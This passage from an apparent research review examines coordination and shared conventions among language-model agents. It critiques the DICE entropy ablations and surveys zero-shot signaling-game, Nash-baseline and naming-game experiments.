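| Single model | 76.4 | 77.9 |
| Three models with fixed settings | 78.5 | 79.4 |
| DICE-PC | 79.8 | 81.2 |

Using three models instead of one adds 2.1 points, even when they are not trained to coordinate. Learning the control settings adds another 1.3 points with one attempt and 1.8 with selection. So less than half of the 4.3-point gain can come from learned coordination, and the experiment does not show how much of that part depends on entropy.

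### Do the ablations isolate equilibrium selection?

*DICE* tests the entropy term by comparing DICE-PC with a version that learns without it. Removing the term lowers the score on AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems, from 86.3% to 80.9%, and the score on a set of logic puzzles from 93.1% to 86.3%. Both scores are also lower than those of the team whose settings were fixed rather than learned, which scored 84.0% and 90.6%.

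This is good evidence that entropy helps DICE-PC learn, but it does not establish why. The bonus may help by improving exploration, since without it the controller may commit too early to the few settings it has tried, even if there is only one equilibrium. A control experiment that kept the controller exploring but left entropy out of its objective would help separate this explanation from equilibrium selection.

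The paper also varies the temperature in text Hanabi by multiplying the whole schedule by a constant.

| Temperature multiplier | Score | Reported uniqueness margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16.1 | 0.032 |
| 0.5 | 17.8 | 0.058 |
| 1 | 18.7 | 0.074 |
| 2 | 18.0 | 0.091 |
| 4 | 15.4 | 0.118 |

All five margins are positive. If they are correct, each setting has a single equilibrium, so the differences in score cannot come from selecting different equilibria. Scores probably fall at high temperatures because of excessive randomness, while the lower scores at low temperatures could come from weaker exploration or less stable learning. Varying the coefficient that limits KL drift produced a similar pattern, with scores of 16.8 at 0.001, 18.7 at 0.01 and 16.2 at 0.1.

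Cross-play could provide more direct evidence. In Overcooked, DICE-PC scored 110.4 in self-play and 110.6 with new partners. But an ordinary debate team scored 101.3 and 108.5, so it did not lose points with new partners either. A better test would train many teams with and without entropy, record which settings each team adopts, then swap members between teams.

The planning results also include an example of agents settling on a poor convention. In tasks with many constraints, failed teams typically agreed on a consistent approach that met common-sense requirements but violated explicit ones.

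### Conventions without training

Other experiments test whether language models already share useful conventions. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) gave models written descriptions of nine small cooperative games without training them on the games. Some models chose each action during play, while others wrote a program to play the game.

One game is the cat-and-dog signaling game from the previous section. Here Alice signals with a light, and revealing the animal lowers the reward by 5. The safe choice with an unfamiliar partner is again to reveal the animal, which gives a total reward of 5.

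Most models did not choose this reliably. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used the light to mean "cat", so it coordinated well with itself. In one game with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro recognized that the code was arbitrary but used it anyway, and GPT-5.2 interpreted the light as "dog". Each model's written reasoning described its choice as the usual or natural one. Several other models turned on the light whichever animal they saw, so Bob could not learn from it which animal they had seen.

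The description of the game also changed the models' behavior. GPT models revealed the animal more often when the signals were red and blue lights instead of a light turned on or off. Some programs assigned signals alphabetically. Programs that followed this rule in English and German would adopt opposite codes, because "cat" comes before "dog" in English, but *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German.

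When models were told that their partner was an identical copy, coordination got worse. GPT-5.2 went from revealing the animal about 75% of the time to about 5%, and otherwise turned on the light for both animals. It acted as though the copies shared a code, but it did not use one consistently.

More capable models did not reliably do better. Qwen3-14B, a small model, found the safe strategy, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking did not. More reasoning effort made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 more likely to reveal the animal, but some smaller models less likely. The programs for Hanabi and Yokai in the previous section coordinated much better, but they came from newer models that could test their code.

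When Hayler and colleagues gave the models a shared written principle to avoid any policy that depends on an arbitrary convention, the models consistently revealed the animal. The instruction reduced coordination failures in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. But it also made models too cautious in games where they could have formed a convention during play.

Shared habits are most useful when agents need to make the same choice. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested copies of one model in one-move games without communication. In most types of two-player game, the copies did better than a Nash equilibrium baseline. But open-weight models did worse than the baseline in games that require players to make different choices.

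A shared bias could cause this pattern. If both copies independently choose the first of two actions 90% of the time, they match in 82% of games, compared with half if they chose uniformly. The bias helps when the agents need to match and hurts when they need to differ, whether or not the models reason about their partners. Larger models were not consistently better in these experiments, and teams of more than two models coordinated much less reliably.

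### Shared conventions in populations of models

Repeated interaction can turn individual habits into a convention for a population. Ashery and colleagues studied this in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) using a naming game, in which pairs of models try to choose the same name. Each model's prompt includes the results of its earlier rounds, so its behavior can change even though its weights do not.

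The populations settled on shared names, and some names won far more often than others. When the choice was between two names, M beat Q, X beat Y, and Alice beat Bob in all 40 runs of each pairing. With the whole alphabet available, individual models favored A before they had any history, and the populations also settled on A.

F beat J in only 24 of 40 runs. Ashery and colleagues count this as a collective bias too, but a fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven about a quarter of the time. The other three pairs provide strong evidence of bias.

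This resembles a reference policy that slightly favors one of two interchangeable actions. Each successful match makes the favored name more common in the models' histories, which makes them more likely to choose it again. But these experiments use no regularizer or training. The randomness comes from how the models sample words and which models are paired.

A language model's sampling temperature is also different from τ. Lowering it makes the model choose its most probable words more often, but does not change the payoffs it was trained to maximize. A team that coordinates better at a low sampling temperature may simply be making fewer random mistakes. The table separates the experiments that used regularization from those that only sampled from existing models.

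| Work | Role of regularization |
|---|---|
| Jacob and colleagues | KL penalty toward human play during search |
| Bakhtin and colleagues | KL penalty toward human play during training and search |
| Xu and colleagues | Fine-tuning toward a policy that piKL computed |
| *DICE*, DICE-PC | Entropy in a small controller's choices, with frozen language models |
| *DICE*, DICE-FT | Entropy bonus and a KL limit while fine-tuning language models |
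| Hayler and colleagues | None, only sampling |
| *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* | None, only sampling |
| Ashery and colleagues | None, only sampling |

Experiments that vary the entropy or KL coefficient while training several language models together appear to be rare. The clearest example from 2026 is in *DICE*, but its tests used DICE-PC, which leaves the language models unchanged. *DICE* also reports average scores rather than the convention each run reached.
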